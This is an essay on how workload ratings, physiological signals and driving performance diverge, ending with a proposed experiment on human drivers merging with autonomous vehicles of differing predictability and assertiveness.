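In their 2019 paper on what workload scales measure, Matthews and colleagues use a classification by the psychologist Peter Hancock. Two measures show an association if they change together, an insensitivity if only one changes, and a dissociation if they change in opposite directions. Many researchers also call insensitivities dissociations. The difference matters because a noisy measure can easily miss a real change, but noise alone is unlikely to produce a consistent change in the wrong direction.

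The 2019 paper also lists ten correlations between workload ratings and performance on attention-demanding tasks, only four of which were significant in the expected direction. In a driving simulator study with 173 people, overall workload ratings correlated at 0.00 with variation in lane position and 0.02 with how quickly drivers responded to a hazard. The drivers were in fatiguing conditions, so the result may not apply to a brief merge.

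Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their n-back experiment with 24 drivers. Measures from the same sensor often correlated strongly, such as theta with alpha (0.91) and skin conductance level with skin conductance responses (0.81). Correlations between sensors showed no clear pattern. Theta correlated negatively with both heart rate and the interval between beats, which makes little sense because the interval shortens as heart rate rises. Errors in the heart recordings probably account for some of the disagreement in this study.

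### When better performance takes more effort

Ratings and performance can also diverge when the sensors work properly. Wickens and Yeh (1988) propose in *Dissociation of performance and subjective measures of workload* that ratings mainly reflect how much total capacity people invest and how heavily they use working memory. In their account, performance also depends on how efficiently people use that capacity and whether their tasks compete for the same kind of capacity.

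This leads to three predictions. People who try harder may perform better and report more workload. Doing two easy tasks at once may feel harder than doing one difficult task, even when people perform the easy tasks better, because coordinating them takes up working memory. And when two tasks compete for the same kind of capacity, performance should suffer more than the workload ratings indicate.

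*The Dissociation of Subjective Measures of Mental Workload and Performance* (Yeh and Wickens, 1984) describes three experiments in which people followed a target with a joystick, searched their memory for items, or did both. In one comparison, a separate symbol on the screen predicted where the cursor would go. It greatly improved tracking, but workload ratings fell by less than the improvement would suggest. Yeh and Wickens attribute the smaller drop in ratings to the extra object people had to watch.

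Their theory also predicted that ratings would respond more to the demands of perceiving and thinking than to those of moving the controls, but only one of four comparisons supported this, and the other three went the opposite way. The idea that investment raises both performance and ratings is more useful for merging, because a driver who concentrates hard on an unfamiliar AV may merge more smoothly than usual and truthfully report more workload.

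### How much unreliability can explain

Random error weakens correlations. If two measures have a true correlation *r* and reliabilities *a* and *b*, researchers can expect to observe a correlation of *r* × √(*ab*). With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.6, this is 0.8 × √0.516, or about 0.57.

These reliabilities are realistic. In Yeh and Wickens's experiments, ratings had a reliability of 0.67 to 0.70 when people gave them after each trial and 0.83 when they gave them after a whole session. The session ratings may have been more consistent because people could compare all the tasks, or because they remembered their general opinion of each one. A rating given straight after a merge is therefore closer to the event but less reliable than one given at the end of the session.

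Unreliable measurement can't explain the near-zero correlations in the 150-person study. Matthews and Reinerman-Jones report reliabilities of 0.857 or higher. At 0.857, a true correlation of 0.8 between two measures would still appear as about 0.69. For it to appear as 0.19, both measures would need reliabilities of about 0.24.

However, those high reliabilities describe how consistently people differed across the twelve conditions. For example, someone with naturally high heart rate variability will have it in all of them. Each person's change from an easy condition to a hard one can be much less reliable. Suppose a measure has a reliability of 0.86 in both easy and tight merges, drivers' scores in the two correlate at 0.75, and the scores are equally spread out in both. The reliability of the change is then (0.86 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or 0.44. A true correlation of 0.8 between the changes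 in two such measures would appear as 0.35.

Weak correlations between changes in the measures are much less convincing evidence against a common cause than weak correlations between their averages. If the correlations are weak mainly because the measures are unreliable, they should grow as researchers average over more merges.

### Timing, kinds of load and differences between people

Some measures may disagree because they cover different periods, as pupil size and heart rate do in a short merge. If so, they should agree better under a long, steady load, or when researchers allow for each signal's delay. Delays are a good explanation for mismatches in short merges and takeovers, but not for those in the 150-person study, because its correlations used averages over whole conditions.

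Measures may also disagree because they respond to different kinds of load. If so, the same pattern should recur whenever researchers impose the same kind of load. For example, fixations became shorter in both the puzzle game and the unmanned vehicle study when there was more to look at. This explanation is easy to abuse, because a researcher can explain any mismatch afterwards by proposing another kind of load. It becomes testable when researchers predict beforehand which measures will respond.

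Differences between people can hide agreement within each person. Suppose one driver's heart rate rises from 60 to 66 in a tight merge and their workload rating rises from 50 to 70. Another driver's heart rate rises from 80 to 86 and their rating from 30 to 50. Each measure rises by the same amount in both drivers, but the driver with the higher heart rate gives the lower ratings. People also differ in which signal responds most, so one driver may sweat while another's pupils widen.

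If this explains the disagreement, correlations should be low across people but higher across merges by the same person. Some evidence supports this prediction. Matthews and colleagues think agreement may be stronger within people, and cite Verwey and Veltman's finding that drivers' workload ratings rose and fell with their steering movements. In the 150-person study, changes from low to high load also showed an "effort" factor, combining heart rate variability and frontal oxygen, that was absent from the averages. But this factor links only two body signals and falls well short of a general workload factor.

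The most radical explanation is that no single quantity called workload exists. If so, correlations between the measures should stay low even when the measures are reliable, cover the same time window and are compared within the same person. Matthews and colleagues doubt that perfect instruments would make the measures interchangeable. Judging how well one is coping, responding physically and deciding where to direct attention are different processes that need not be closely related.

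The evidence is strong against the strict view that workload is a single quantity, on which every good measure should give nearly the same answer. It is weaker against the looser view that task demand affects several partly independent processes. Under the looser view, researchers should expect only moderate correlations between measures within the same person.

### Keeping workload or dropping it

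Researchers who keep the concept of workload can treat it as a useful summary and combine several measures, an approach that has some practical support. In the 150-person study, body signals explained about 24% of the variation in accuracy on the map task, and questionnaires about people's mental state explained another 15%. The questionnaires added much less on the video task. Abich, Matthews and Reinerman-Jones (2015), in *Individual Differences In Ugv Operation*, conclude that predicting performance may require both kinds of measure, at least for some tasks.

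Averaging workload measures into one index can hide useful information. On the map task, lower heart rate variability and lower beta activity each predicted higher accuracy. Researchers usually read low heart rate variability as high load and low beta activity as low load, so the two would partly cancel out in an index that used those readings. The index also depends on which sensors are available, since one made up of four EEG measures and one rating would mostly reflect EEG.

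One solution is to choose the weights that best predict an outcome such as collisions, then test them on new drivers, but the same weights may not work for another task. Abich (2013), in *Investigating The Universality And Comprehensive Ability Of Measures*, found no measure or set of measures that worked universally, and recommended choosing a set for each task.

The alternative is to stop measuring workload and report specific quantities, such as response time, looking time or rated effort. Matthews and colleagues set out this case, building on De Winter's view of the NASA-TLX. They doubt that workload can be measured at all because it has no agreed definition. They compare it to "level of aspiration", an idea that was popular in psychology around 1940 and, according to Paul Meehl, simply faded away.

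Specific quantities, such as looking time, are safer to report than workload. If drivers look at an AV for 1.2 seconds longer than at a human-driven car, that stays true whatever researchers later decide about workload. But a list of such results gives little guidance about new situations. For example, a theory of limited capacity predicts that a driver busy with a difficult merge will have trouble following a phone call, which can't be predicted from looking time alone.

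In studies of merging, it makes sense to report each quantity separately and treat higher workload as one possible explanation of the whole pattern. Testing that explanation against others requires an experiment in which they predict different results.

### A merging study that could separate the explanations

Scarì and colleagues found that drivers looked longer at an AV, which could reflect workload, caution, uncertainty or longer encounters. The following design would help to separate these explanations, but nobody seems to have tried it.

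Each driver merges 24 times with each of four AVs. Each AV has its own block of trials, with a few practice merges first, and the order of the blocks varies between drivers. To vary assertiveness, two of the AVs always slow down to yield, and two always speed up to go first. Within each pair, the predictable AV always begins to change speed two seconds after the driver gets control. The unpredictable one begins after one, two or three seconds, eight times each in random order.

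The main comparison uses only the merges in which the AV begins at two seconds. For the predictable AV, the researchers choose eight merges in advance, from similar points in the block. In these merges, both AVs start in the same place and move in the same way, so any difference in how drivers respond must come from what they learned in earlier merges with each AV.

Because of this control, the AVs follow fixed programs, so drivers can't negotiate with them as they could with a person. The unpredictable AVs are also only mildly unpredictable, since drivers can learn who will go first. An AV that sometimes yielded would be harder to predict, but it would also be less assertive than one that never did, which would again confound predictability with assertiveness.

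In half of the merges, including four of the eight in the main comparison, drivers also do a spoken 1-back task with a digit every two seconds. The task adds a known load and tests spare capacity. A 16-second merge leaves time for about seven answers, or 28 over four merges. If the unpredictable AV takes up more capacity, drivers should make more errors on the task.

After every merge, drivers rate mental demand and, separately, how clear it was what the other car would do. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.6, averaging four raises it to about 0.86. An eye tracker records how long drivers look at the AV, and researchers divide this by the time until the cars are no longer on a collision course. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the unpredictable AV compared with the predictable one.

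| Explanation | Share of time looking at the AV | Rated mental demand | Errors on the digits | Other expected differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher workload | Higher | Higher | More | Lower clarity ratings, if uncertainty causes the extra work |
| Uncertainty without extra work | Same or higher | Same | Same | Lower clarity ratings |
| Caution | Higher | Same or slightly higher | Same | Earlier braking and more distance from the AV |
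| Longer encounter only | Same | Same | Same | Longer total looking time |

Frightened drivers might also rate mental demand higher and make more errors on the digits. Varying assertiveness separately from predictability helps to identify fear, because an AV that speeds up to get in front should be more frightening than one that yields, however predictable it is. If errors and ratings depend on assertiveness and hardly at all on predictability, fear is a better explanation than the work of predicting the AV.

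Cautious driving could still hide workload, because braking early makes the rest of the merge easier. Researchers could check this by having cruise control hold the driver's speed for the first few seconds of some merges. If digit errors rise only when drivers can't slow down, drivers were probably driving cautiously to keep their workload down.

The digit task should also help show whether looking time can serve as a general measure of workload. In Nilsson and colleagues' intersection experiment, drivers spent less time looking at the other car when they were doing n-back tasks. If the digit task raises mental demand ratings but reduces looking time, while the unpredictable AV raises both, researchers could treat longer looking as a sign of higher workload only if they knew which kind of load the driver was under.

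With 96 merges per driver, researchers could also correlate ratings with looking share within each person, separately for merges with and without the digits. If the correlation is weak for single merges but strong for averages of similar merges, unreliable measurement explains much of the disagreement. If it stays near zero for averages too, ratings and looking share are probably measuring different things.
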